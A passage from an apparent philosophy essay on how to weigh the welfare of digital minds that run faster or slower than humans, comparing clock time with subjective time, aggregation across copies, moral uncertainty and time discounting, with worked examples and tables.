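Suppose each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y* milliseconds. Pain then fills a fraction

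*x* / (*x* + *y*)

of the time. If the bursts come *s* times as often but remain the same length, the fraction is

*sx* / (*x* + *y*).

It cannot be greater than 1, and it reaches 1 when the gaps have vanished, at *s* = (*x* + *y*)/*x*. Speeding up can therefore multiply the amount of pain by at most

1 + *y*/*x*.

If the bursts and gaps are equally long, pain fills half the time at normal speed and can at most double. If the gaps are nine times as long as the bursts, it can increase at most tenfold. For a millionfold increase, ordinary pain would have to be present for only a millionth of the time. A person awake for 16 hours a day would then have only about 28 minutes of experience in 80 years.

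This is really a clock-time view. The faster mind suffers more because it is in pain for more milliseconds of clock time, which a stopwatch running only during the bursts could measure. Mogensen therefore doesn't count the model as a reason to care about felt duration.

The model is also speculative. Herzog and colleagues' results suggest that the content of experience changes in jumps, but Mogensen points out that this doesn't require gaps. A liquid crystal screen holds each image until the next one replaces it, and consciousness could work the same way. There is also no evidence that the bursts would stay the same length if they came more often. If they shrank in proportion to the gaps, pain would fill the same fraction of the time as before.

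If a digital mind runs faster because its whole computer runs faster, its bursts should shrink by the same factor. Under the gap model, the mind in case A then gets no extra weight. Even a factor of two would require the bursts to stay at their human length while the rest of the mind ran 1,000 times faster. If bursts and gaps are equally long in humans, the bursts could then come at most twice as often, so each would have to take in 500 times as much thought as a human's.

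The limit would disappear if frames took up no time, since any number of them could then fit into a second, an observation *The Subject in Subjective Time* credits to Michael St. Jules. One would then add up frames rather than milliseconds, and a mind with *k* times as many frames would suffer *k* times as much. The draft considers instantaneous frames unlikely because a person could experience any two of sight, hearing and pain together only if their frames occurred at exactly the same instant.

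### Density of information

Subjective time may depend on how much information a mind processes per clock second, whether as thoughts or perceptions. This would explain why a digital mind with faster hardware goes through more subjective time. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft (2020) quotes the psychologist Dan Zakay's observation that people remember an interval as longer if they spent it memorising a complicated figure rather than a simple one. This is weak evidence for the view, because an effect on memory shows little about how long the interval felt.

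According to Mogensen, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee examined several theories of this kind and rejected them. Lee also worries that there may be no natural unit for measuring an amount of conscious processing. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more electric charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Similar trains of thought in two humans could perhaps count as similar amounts of processing, but there may be no such basis for comparing a human with a very different mind.

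Computer operations can't serve as the missing unit of subjective time. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, simulating the electrical activity inside each neuron takes about 10,000 times as many operations as simulating only the spikes. If both methods reproduced the same mind at the same speed, the more detailed one wouldn't give it 10,000 times as much subjective time. Bits of sensory information can't serve as the unit either. Someone who looks up from a blank wall to a busy street takes in much more information per second, but if they have a headache, looking at the street doesn't make it last longer.

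These examples suggest that density combines how fast a mind runs with how much it processes at once. A larger visual field increases density without adding subjective time. So even with an agreed unit of information, we would still have to work out how much of the density came from speed.

The lack of a unit for subjective duration is less of a problem when comparing copies of the same mind. If two emulations of one brain go through the same states and one does so 1,000 times as fast, the faster one has 1,000 times as much subjective time per second of clock time in any reasonable unit, because both runs contain the same number of units. The ratio becomes uncertain when the minds have different structures, as with a person and a language model.

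A clear ratio still doesn't show that the amount matters. *The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to narrow this gap by looking at how people measure other things in the brain. Suppose a brain processes some quantity of a hormone, then processes the same quantity at half speed. Nobody would say it processed twice as much the second time. But measuring how much hormone was in use at regular clock intervals and adding up the readings would give double the total, because each molecule would appear in twice as many readings. Adding up the level of pain at regular clock intervals is the same procedure.

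The draft suggests measuring experience like water flowing through a pipe. The volume that passes each second depends on both the width of the pipe and the speed of the flow, so a snapshot of the pipe doesn't show it. Similarly, a snapshot of a mind in pain might show how intense the pain is but not how much of it the mind is going through.

This is a good reply to the idea that clock time is the only neutral way to measure pain, but it doesn't prove that pain is like flowing water. The draft raises the possibility that a level of happiness is more like the kind of liquid in the pipe than the amount of it. It also raises a concern about mental states that stay the same for a while. If nothing changes during a pain, it is less obvious what flows.

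### Possibilities for action

According to Mogensen, Prosser thinks that perceiving something includes perceiving possible actions. A batter who sees a slow ball also sees that there is time to step forward, adjust the bat and swing. On this view, time seems to slow down when a person perceives more possible actions within a given interval. Mogensen thinks this is close enough to Arstila's and Phillips's views that the same objection applies: the number of things someone could do during a pain seems irrelevant to how bad the pain is.

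*The Subject in Subjective Time* describes a case that strengthens the objection, although the draft uses it for a different purpose. A surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic gives a patient one drug that prevents all movement and another that will erase the memory of the operation. The patient can't act during the surgery, but nobody would think this makes the pain shorter or less bad.

A defender of Prosser might also count mental actions, such as shifting attention or deciding to think about something else, some of which the patient can still do. But the theory would then measure subjective duration by the pace of thought, much as Arstila's does, and its defender would also have to explain why that pace matters.

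The original theory's results for digital minds also depend on the mind's body. In an equally fast virtual world, an emulation at *k* = 1,000 has about 1,000 times as many opportunities to act per clock second as a human. If it controls an ordinary robot instead, it can begin few movements before the motors respond. But moving the same mind from one body to the other shouldn't change how much its headache matters.

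### Evidence from animals

Animals are the nearest thing we have to natural examples of minds that run at different speeds. The best-studied measure is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. It is about 60 hertz (flashes per second) for humans and 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird. Mogensen gives a range of 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. Rethink Priorities lists about 15 for the leatherback turtle. About two-thirds of the species in the review score lower than humans.

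If subjective time rose in proportion to these rates, a flycatcher would experience 2.4 subjective years per calendar year, a leatherback turtle 0.25, and an insect at 350 hertz nearly six.

There are good reasons not to read the figures this way. The human threshold falls in dim light, but time doesn't seem to pass faster. The buzz of a fly keeps the same pitch even when its flight becomes harder to follow. Many fast reactions happen without conscious thought, as when people pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the pain. Some researchers measure only the response of the retina, which may differ from what the animal sees. Related animals can also have very different thresholds, for example about 27 hertz for trout and 72 for salmon.

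Schukraft estimates a 70% chance that subjective time differs significantly between species, meaning that some animals have experiences at least twice as fast as some others for at least half their waking lives. He puts songbirds and honeybees at two to ten times the human rate and expects the fastest animal rate to be no more than 100 times the slowest.

The review of flicker fusion shows how he reached the 70%. He gives a 45% chance that humans ever experience genuine changes in subjective time. If they do, he thinks there is a 90% chance that species differ, and if they don't, a 55% chance:

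0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.71.

He then gives a 55% chance that, if species differ, flicker fusion roughly tracks the difference under ideal conditions. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 39%. These figures are his judgements rather than measured frequencies, and he says new experiments could change them considerably.

Schukraft's estimate is about whether the differences exist. He argues that they matter by comparing duration with intensity. When two animals receive the same electric shock, what counts is how much it hurts each of them, not the voltage. He sees no reason to treat duration differently, so he thinks what should count is how long the pain feels to each animal.

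The comparison shows that we should measure the pain rather than its cause. If someone touches a stove for one second and the burn hurts for an hour, the pain lasts an hour. But people who count clock time can agree, because they mean an hour by the clock. To rule out their view, Schukraft needs a further reason for measuring the pain by how long it feels.

For software, flicker fusion would often be the wrong test. An emulation running at human speed with a camera that takes 1,000 pictures per second could detect flicker that no human can see, but it wouldn't think any faster than a human. An emulation at *k* = 1,000 with a camera that takes 60 pictures per second would receive a new picture only once every 17 subjective seconds. It would think a thousand times as fast as a human but, measured by the clock, be no better at detecting flicker.

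The animal evidence can show that the human rate may not be special. If some animals experience more per second than humans, it is easier to believe that software could too. But the differences Schukraft expects are far smaller than a *k* of 1,000, let alone a million, so the evidence can't show that experience keeps increasing in proportion to speed at those values.

### The weight of a clock second

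Each theory implies a weight, *w*(*k*), for one clock second in a mind at speed *k*, relative to a second of equally intense experience in a human. The table applies these weights to case A, assuming the mind's experience is as intense on average as a human's. For the theories of felt duration, it also assumes that felt duration matters, which Mogensen denies.

| What one counts | Weight per clock second | Case A, in human-equivalent years |
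|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 1 | 10 |
| Amount of mental activity | *k* | 10,000 |
| Speed of thought relative to outside events | *k* when watching the physical world, 1 in a virtual world at its own pace | 10,000 or 10 |
| Frames that take up no time | *k* | 10,000 |
| Bursts of fixed length with shrinking gaps | the smaller of *k* and 1 + *y*/*x* | 20 if *x* = *y* |
| Bursts and gaps that shrink together | 1 | 10 |
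| Density of information | *k* for a faster copy of the same mind, unclear for other minds | 10,000 |
| Possible actions | from about 1 to *k*, depending on the body | 10 to 10,000 |

Only the value of case A depends on the theory. Cases B and C are worth 10,000 and 10 in every row, because a mind at human speed always has a weight of 1.

The ratio of thought to outside events and the number of possible actions are poor measures of welfare, because an emulation can change either one just by switching cameras or bodies. The bounded weight requires bursts of experience to keep their human length while everything around them speeds up, which is unlikely in an emulation that runs faster as a whole. For case A, the serious options are therefore weights of 1 and *k*.

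## Adding up welfare across minds that run at different speeds

To total the welfare in an outcome, one needs the weight of a clock second and three other numbers. For *n* minds that all run at speed *k*,

total welfare = *n* × *i* × *w*(*k*) × *t*.

Here *t* is clock time and *i* is the average intensity of the minds' experiences, which is positive if they are mostly pleasant and negative if they are mostly unpleasant. The weight *w*(*k*) is 1 for people who count clock time and *k* for people who count subjective time. If an outcome contains several kinds of mind, one works out a total for each kind and adds the totals.

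The table assumes that every mind has an average intensity of 1.

| Case | Total in subjective time | Total in clock time |
|---|---|---|
| A: one digital mind, *k* = 1,000 | 1 × 1 × 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 10 |
| B: 1,000 digital minds, *k* = 1 | 1,000 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 10,000 | 1,000 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 10,000 |
| C: one human | 1 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 10 |

A and B contain the same amount of subjective time, so by that measure A would be better if its mind were even slightly happier than B's minds. Measured by clock time, A would be better only if its mind were more than 1,000 times as happy as B's minds.

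The average intensity must be taken over the same kind of time as the weight. Suppose an emulation is happy (*i* = 1) for half a year at *k* = 1,000 and miserable (*i* = −1) for half a year at *k* = 10. Its average intensity over clock time is zero. Over subjective time it is 0.98, because the emulation has 500 good subjective years and only five bad ones. Its welfare is therefore 0 in clock time and 495 in subjective time. Multiplying the clock-time average by the subjective weight wrongly gives a subjective welfare of zero instead of 495.

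### One fast mind or many slow ones

A and B need about the same computing power, so someone who can afford one can usually afford the other. Suppose the hardware can run *H* minds at human speed, and computing costs the same per subjective second at any speed. Then *n* × *k* = *H*, and the totals are

subjective total = *H* × *i* × *t*,

clock total = *H* × *i* × *t* / *k*.

The subjective total doesn't depend on how one divides the hardware, but the clock total grows as the minds slow down. With *H* = 1,000, the hardware could run a million minds at a thousandth of human speed. In ten calendar years, each would have less than four days of experience, yet their clock total would be ten million years, 1,000 times B's.

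Memory costs break the subjective tie in favour of a few fast minds, while the energy costs of very fast hardware favour slower ones. If the cost of one mind per clock second is

*m* + *ck* + *hk*²,

with *m* for memory, *c* for computing and *h* for the extra energy, then a subjective second is cheapest at *k* = √(*m*/*h*). The next table uses invented prices of *m* = 0.1, *c* = 1 and *h* = 10⁻⁷, and a budget of 1,000 per clock second.

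| *k* | Minds running at once | Clock years per calendar year | Subjective years per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,901 | 9,901 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 909 | 909 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 909 |

In the last row, the budget pays for one mind for about eight hours a year. At these prices, someone who counts subjective time would choose a speed near 1,000, but would lose only about 9% of that time by choosing 1 or a million. If memory cost four times as much as computing at human speed, the fast mind would get nearly five times as many subjective years as the minds at *k* = 1.

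Someone who counts clock time would always choose the slowest speed available. At these prices, the budget could pay for almost 10,000 minds at 10⁻¹⁰ of human speed, Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest speed worth choosing. Over ten years, those minds would have about five minutes of experience in total, but they would count as 100,000 years of clock time. A defender of clock time could reply that such slow minds would have no experiences at all, but would then have to explain at what speed experience stops.

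### Whether identical minds count separately

B's total is correct only if its 1,000 minds have separate experiences. But if they are copies of one program, start in the same state and live in identical virtual worlds, they all go through the same states. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they have only one. If Unification is true and B's minds are all identical, B contains ten subjective years of experience, the same as C, and A contains 1,000 times as much as either.

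The only explicit opinion Bostrom could find in the literature was the philosopher Zuboff's, which favoured Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. Surgeons swap small matching parts until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you end up on the other side, yet you did not move at any point. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. Throughout the operation there are two lumps of brain matter, and each can have its own experience whichever person it belongs to.

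Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, and torturing someone would add no harm if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Nobody could then add any pain or pleasure to the world, and creating A, B or C would make no difference.

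Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation in such a universe. Most observers who measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation correctly find 2.7 kelvins, while a few get 3.1 by mistake. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because more observers get it. If identical experiences counted only once, the correct reading would no longer count as more common than the mistaken one.

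These are good reasons to count copies separately, but they don't settle how much a copy is worth. Someone could accept that B contains 1,000 experiences and still think that repeating a life adds less value than living a new one. This question arises mainly for copies that stay exactly alike. Once B's minds meet different people or read different books, they have different experiences, and those count separately even under Unification. The same question arises for A if its mind repeats one subjective year 10,000 times, with its memory reset each time.

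In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, and that running it in half the time produces the same experience. These claims support a subjective total of *n* × *k* × *t* for *n* equally complex minds running at *k* times human speed for clock time *t*.

Counting the runs requires knowing when two circuits are separate. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer in half lengthwise, so that every wire becomes two thinner wires. Drawing an imaginary line down a wire changes nothing, because current could still flow across the line if something blocked one side. Inserting an insulator removes that possibility, and the two halves could then respond differently to different inputs. Bostrom thinks one mind becomes two at this point, and that moving the halves apart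 afterwards makes no difference.

A computer that duplicates each logic gate and combines the results after every operation therefore runs one mind, although we would count two if we added up chips or electrical signals.

Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. Imagine that a computer's gates each give the right output with some probability, and that it happens to run a conscious program without error. The computer has run the program if its gates are almost perfectly reliable, but has only imitated it if their outputs are pure chance. It is implausible that the experience suddenly disappears at some level of reliability in between, so Bostrom suggests that its quantity falls gradually, while the experience feels the same. If each of B's minds had a quantity of 0.85, B would contain 8,500 subjective years.

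The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* raises the related question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If they could, the welfare formula would need another factor, separate from *k*.

### Long lives and fair shares

The formula doesn't account for how welfare is divided among lives. If none of the minds continues after the ten calendar years, A is one life of 10,000 subjective years, while B is 1,000 lives of ten subjective years each. People who care about equality, or about the shape of whole lives, may therefore disagree that A and B are equally valuable.

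Some think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has had less. One way to express this is to take the square root of each life's subjective years before adding them up. B then comes to about 3,162 and A to 100. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but any rule of this kind favours B, because A gives all its subjective years to one mind.

Others think death is bad in itself, beyond the welfare it prevents. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that this would matter a great deal if companies kept deleting digital minds and replacing them with newer ones. If each death counts as a loss of five subjective years of welfare, A is worth 9,995 years and B only 5,000.

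| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up subjective years | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Subtract five subjective years per death | 9,995 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Add up the square roots of subjective lifetimes | 100 | 3,162 | 3.2 |

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss minds that are mature when they start running and could live very long, but last only briefly unless someone pays for more time. Dying early may be a large loss to them, or unfair when others live out long lives. This could give B's minds an especially strong claim to more time. That claim would be a reason to help them once they exist, but it would not show that their ten years were worth more.

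It also matters which minds already exist. A strict person-affecting view gives us moral reason to make existing people happier, but none to create more happy people. Suppose one emulation at *k* = 1 receives enough extra hardware to run 1,000 minds for ten years. Running it at *k* = 1,000 would give it another 9,990 subjective years, whereas creating 999 copies would give it nothing, and on this view the copies' happy lives are no reason to create them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore note that speed is especially relevant to person-affecting views. They add that most people would reject the strict view because it implies, among other things, that there is no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version could give new minds some weight, but less than existing ones.

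### Minds that get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a super-beneficiary from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status, even if it gains no more than a human would.

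"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists subjective speed as one of nine ways digital minds could gain far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Digital minds could also reproduce quickly, cost less to keep alive, feel pleasure more often or more intensely, have stronger desires or ones that are easier to satisfy, achieve more, or have a size better suited to producing welfare. Some of these ways matter only on particular theories of well-being, but with several, it is more likely that at least one will work.

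Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They think subjective time is the right measure of what a mind gains from a longer life, but they rely on Bostrom and Yudkowsky for this and don't give a new argument.

On Hanson's account of cost, a faster mind gets no more subjective years per dollar over a wide range of speeds. But speed lets one individual keep benefiting from more money. A digital mind running 1,000 times faster than a human can buy 999 extra subjective years within one calendar year, while a rich human can't buy even one.

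If welfare is measured by clock time alone, running a mind faster uses more hardware without adding welfare, though the other routes to an advantage remain. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At human speed, that is 120 times as much life on either measure. Putting all ten minds' computing into one mind at *k* = 10 leaves the subjective ratio at 120 but reduces the clock ratio to 12. Running that mind at *k* = 120 for a month reduces the clock ratio to 1.

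*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises the original paper for confusing two claims, that one digital mind could gain more than a human and that a large number of them could outweigh humans. The ease of copying digital minds supports only the second claim. Speed supports the first, which is therefore weaker if we count clock time rather than subjective time, although more intense pleasures could still support it.

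Shulman and Bostrom's main practical proposal is to give 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could also do very well, because the economy would be many orders of magnitude larger than today's. The proposal still works if digital minds' welfare isn't counted in subjective time, though it does require those minds to be efficient and productive.

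### Averaging the two measures

Someone who can't decide between clock time and subjective time might give each a 50% chance of being right and average the two. For a mind at *k* = 1,000, the result depends on the unit.

If a human second counts as 1, a second of the fast mind's experience is worth 1 or 1,000, for an average of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5 human seconds.

If the fast mind's second counts as 1, a human second is worth 1 or 0.001, for an average of 0.5005. A fast second is then worth 1/0.5005, or about two human seconds. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, but the answers differ by a factor of 250.

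The choice of unit can reverse a decision. Suppose a doctor can spare either one fast mind or 100 humans from one clock second of equally intense pain. In human units, the fast mind's pain counts for 500.5 and the humans' for 100. In the fast mind's units, its pain counts for 1 and the humans' for about 50.

| Chance that subjective time is right | Value of a fast second, human unit fixed | Value of a fast second, fast mind's unit fixed |
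|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 500.5 | 2 |
| 99% | 990 | 91 |

This resembles a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and reason that the other is equally likely to hold half or twice as much. The other envelope therefore seems to be worth 1.25 times what you have, on average, but by the same reasoning you should then switch back. Shiller (2024) explains the mistake in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, using envelopes of $10 and $20. "What you have" is $20 if switching would halve it and $10 if switching would double it, so the calculation treats two different amounts as one unit.

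Money has a common unit, the dollar, which removes the puzzle. Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) argues that moral theories have no common unit. Averaging works if someone knows what matters and is unsure only about the facts. But multiplying every value in a moral theory by 1,000 changes none of the choices it supports, so any average over several theories depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

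Tomasik prefers to imagine a moral parliament, in which supporters of each theory bargain over resources. In a charity, supporters of subjective time might spend half the budget on fast minds, while supporters of clock time decide how to spend the other half. This avoids setting an exchange rate, but it is less useful for a choice that can't be divided, like the doctor's.

Another method is the zero–one rule, which gives the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1 on every theory. If the only possible victims are the fast mind and *N* humans, the doctor should be indifferent when

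*N* = √1,000 ≈ 32.

Adding a million other humans to the possible victims raises this number to about 500, while adding a million other fast minds instead lowers it to about two. The exchange rate therefore depends on who else is in the comparison, even if the doctor can't help them. Tomasik doesn't endorse the rule as a general solution, and it can't handle theories with no best or worst outcome.

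Shiller and St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, defend using human welfare as a fixed unit when comparing species and letting the values assigned to other animals vary. People know from experience how bad a pain feels, and learning how many neurons are involved wouldn't make it feel worse. But they are unsure how much other animals suffer in comparison. St. Jules extends this argument to artificial systems, while Shiller advises against simply applying his project's method to non-biological minds.

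For digital minds, the argument works best when the uncertainty is about facts. Someone may be sure that pain matters in proportion to how much of it there is, but unsure whether faster hardware produces more pain per clock second. She knows what a second of human pain is like, so 500.5 is a reasonable estimate. That estimate is harder to defend for someone who knows everything that happens in both minds and is unsure only whether clock time or subjective time determines how bad pain is. Shiller's project avoids this second kind of uncertainty by assuming a single theory of value.

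Shiller thinks that similar moral theories can share a scale if they are calibrated properly. The human second seems to be a good common unit because the clock and subjective measures agree about every mind that runs at human speed. But a fast mind could make the same case for its own second, because the two measures also agree about the relative welfare of minds that all run at *k* = 1,000.

A commenter in *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* raises this objection by imagining an alien that fixes its own unit and concludes that humans are worth more in expectation than aliens. In the doctor's case, a human doctor would help the fast mind, while a fast doctor would help the 100 humans. St. Jules accepts that his method can lead to such disagreements, but thinks they are no worse than other disagreements about what matters. An emulation that remembers being human could use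 either unit, with no clear reason to choose one over the other.

It is therefore better to calculate each outcome on both measures before averaging. B is as good as A in subjective time and much better in clock time, so anyone unsure only about which of these two measures is right should choose B, whichever unit is fixed. When the measures favour different options, a decision that depends on the 500.5 figure also depends on the choice to fix the human unit.

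### Counting speed more than once

A common mistake is to count speed twice, once in *k* and again in a general weight for the kind of mind. *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* reports that Schukraft's work led Rethink Priorities to use flicker-fusion rates when assigning moral weights to animals. Suppose a bird has 2.4 subjective years per calendar year, and its moral weight already includes that factor. Counting its life in subjective years as well multiplies its welfare by 2.4 twice, or by 5.76. For the mind in A, the same mistake turns 10,000 into ten million. To avoid this, one can use a weight that reflects only how much welfare the mind can have at a single moment, and account for speed only in *w*(*k*).

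Multiplying throughput by *k* also counts speed twice, because throughput already includes both the number of copies and their speed. If 1,000 copies run at *k* = 10, they produce 10,000 subjective years per calendar year, not 100,000. The agents that translated Bun wrote about six and a half years' worth of speech between them. Someone who multiplied this by 20, because the model writes 20 times as fast as people speak, would get 130 years from the same text.

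Running a mind faster doesn't make its pain more intense, though people may assume it does. In the forum thread on clock speed, Pablo Stafforini argued that running a program faster leaves the amount of pain unchanged and only makes it denser, and Tomasik agreed that the 20 steps of a happiness algorithm matter equally at any speed. A headache that lasts an hour at human speed takes 3.6 clock seconds at *k* = 1,000, but it is still one hour of the same headache in subjective time. The emulation has 1,000 times as much pain per clock second, but the weight *w*(*k*) already accounts for that. Multiplying *i* by 1,000 as well would count one hour of headache as 1,000 hours.

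## Choosing the clock for discounting

A good year has the same weight in the totals for A, B and C whether it comes first or last. Economists usually discount instead, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes, at some rate per year. For a mind at *k* = 1,000, that rate could apply to each calendar year or to each subjective year. At 1% a year, the choice changes the value of case A by a factor of 95.

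### The Ramsey rule

Economists break the discount rate into parts with the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving inspired it:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

Mogensen defines the terms in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*. The discount rate, *r*, is the lowest riskless return that makes a project worth paying for out of present consumption. Consumption grows at rate *g*, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half the benefit from one more unit. The rate of pure time preference is *δ*. With *δ* = 1%, *η* = 1 and *g* = 2%, a project that costs 100 now must pay back at least 103 next year.

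The *ηg* term applies to goods, not welfare. A meal does less for a rich person than for a poor one, but as Ahmed points out in *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018), every unit of welfare is by definition worth as much as the last. The values of A, B and C are amounts of welfare, so growth gives no reason to discount them.

Economists disagree about *δ*. In the debate over climate policy, according to Mogensen, William Nordhaus used 1.5% a year and Nicholas Stern used 0.1%. After a century, Nordhaus's rate leaves welfare with 22% of its weight and Stern's leaves it with 90%. But Stern rejected pure time preference, and his 0.1% is the yearly chance that humanity dies out. It is clearer to give that chance its own symbol, the hazard rate *h*:

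*r* = *δ* + *h* + *ηg*.

For humans, all these rates are per calendar year. For faster minds, each part needs its own answer.

### The value of A and B on each clock

Suppose a mind at speed *k* gets one unit of welfare per subjective year and lives for *T* clock years. In a short stretch of clock time d*t*, it gets *k* d*t* units. If *δ* is a rate per clock year, welfare at clock time *t* has a weight of e^(−*δt*), and the life is worth

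∫₀ᵀ *k* e^(−*δt*) d*t* = *k*(1 − e^(−*δT*))/*δ*.

If *δ* is a rate per subjective year, the weight at clock time *t* is e^(−*δkt*), because the mind has lived through *kt* subjective years by then. The life is then worth

∫₀ᵀ *k* e^(−*δkt*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−*δkT*))/*δ*.

Discounting by subjective time at a rate *δ* limits the value of a life to 1/*δ*. At 1% per subjective year, no life is worth more than 100 undiscounted subjective years, however fast the mind runs or however long it lives. With clock discounting, the limit is *k*/*δ*, where *k* is the number of subjective years the mind experiences per calendar year. At 1% per calendar year, a mind with *k* = 1,000 has a limit of 100,000 undiscounted subjective years.

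Over ten clock years at a 1% discount rate, A is worth 9,516 with clock discounting and 100 with subjective discounting. B is worth 9,516 either way, because each of its minds has a *k* of 1 and is worth 9.516 under both formulas. A and B contain the same amount of subjective time, but subjective discounting makes B worth about 95 times as much as A.

It does this by discounting nearly all of A's decade to almost nothing. Half of A's discounted value comes from the first 69 subjective years, which take 25 calendar days. The nine and a half years after the first six months add less than 1%.

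People who measure welfare in clock time also have to choose a clock for discounting. On their measure, A's mind gets one unit of welfare per clock year instead of 1,000, so both of its values fall by a factor of 1,000.

| Value of A at 1% | *δ* per clock year | *δ* per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare in subjective time | 9,516 | 100 |
| Welfare in clock time | 9.5 | 0.1 |

All four combinations are consistent, and an argument for one way of measuring welfare doesn't settle how to discount it.

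A common mistake is to take a discount rate that humans use per calendar year and apply it per subjective year. At *k* = 1,000, a rate of 1% per clock year equals 0.001% per subjective year, whereas 1% per subjective year equals 1,000% per clock year, compounded continuously. The mistake removes 99% of A's value without justification.

### Fast minds and frozen minds

Under clock discounting, fast minds avoid most of the loss. At human speed, 10,000 subjective years take 10,000 calendar years and are worth 100. At *k* = 1,000 they take a decade and are worth 9,516. At *k* = 10⁶ they take less than four days and lose almost no value.

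Whether this is a loophole depends on why someone discounts. If they discount because they care about the calendar date, the fast mind does get its welfare sooner. But many people discount because experiences far ahead in their own lives don't move them much. It isn't obvious why faster hardware would change that, since the mind would still live through 999 subjective years before reaching its thousandth.

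Freezing has the opposite effect. Suppose doctors freeze a dying woman and revive her 1,000 calendar years later, and she then lives another 72 years. With clock discounting at 1%, those 72 years are worth about 20 hours today. With subjective discounting, they are worth 51 years, because she experienced no time while frozen. Most people take little interest in being frozen. This could mean that they discount by the calendar, but it could equally mean that they don't expect to be revived.

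If people discount by subjective time, they can make distant rewards more valuable to themselves by slowing down. The economist Tyler Cowen describes a similar trick in Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008). A traveller leaves a penny in a savings account, flies at close to the speed of light and comes home a billionaire, having hardly aged. Cowen sees this as using fuel to lower one's time preference. An emulation could do the same without the fuel by running more slowly. At 5% interest, a penny takes about 520 years to become a billion dollars, which an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed (*k* = 0.001) would experience as about six months.

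### Whether lateness matters in itself

Most moral philosophers think *δ* should be zero. Simon Caney, whom Mogensen quotes, argues that when a person lives does not affect how deserving she is or how pressing her needs are. Derek Parfit and Cowen compare time with space. They argue that if it is wrong to care less about people because they live far away, it seems equally wrong to care less because they live later. Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible". If they are right, A is worth 10,000 before any allowance for risk, whichever clock we use.

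Cowen also raises an objection from relativity in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of relativity*. He imagines astronauts who fly at nearly the speed of light and return to Earth millions of years from now, having barely aged. At any ordinary discount rate per Earth year, their safe landing is worth practically nothing today, so there would be no point in giving them enough fuel to land. Cowen finds this hard to accept and asks how the astronauts differ from anyone else who will be alive at that date.

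A defender of discounting could use the astronauts' own proper time, by which the landing is only a short while away. This works for the astronauts but not for people born on Earth during the trip, who have no clock of their own that has been running since the launch. It also doesn't change the discount for A, because a clock beside a fast computer shows the same ten years as the clock on the wall. To treat A's mind like the astronauts, we would have to discount by how much it has experienced.

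*Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism* shows how a preference for sooner benefits can make observers disagree about which outcome is better. Two patients in comas have brain implants. Ten minutes after surgery, one implant starts to give a burst of pleasure every second and the other a burst of discomfort, and the two cancel out. Suppose instead that the patients are on spacecraft that pass each other so fast that each sees the other's clock run at half speed, and both implants are switched on as they pass. By the clock of the patient with the pleasure implant, the pleasure starts after ten minutes and the discomfort after 20, so the implants together seem to do more good than harm. By the other patient's clock, the discomfort starts first, so they seem to do more harm than good.

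The post's author would rather give up the idea that all frames of reference are equally valid. Several replies suggest a less drastic solution, which is to track each patient's welfare in that patient's own time. Every observer then agrees that both implants start after ten minutes. This works because the two clocks share a starting point, the moment the spacecraft pass. People who have never met, or don't exist yet, have no such starting point.

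### Defences of pure time preference

A few philosophers defend a positive *δ*. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, imagines someone locked in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One would kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 in 70 years. Many of the people he has asked think she should stop the first. Lloyd agrees that closeness in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save.

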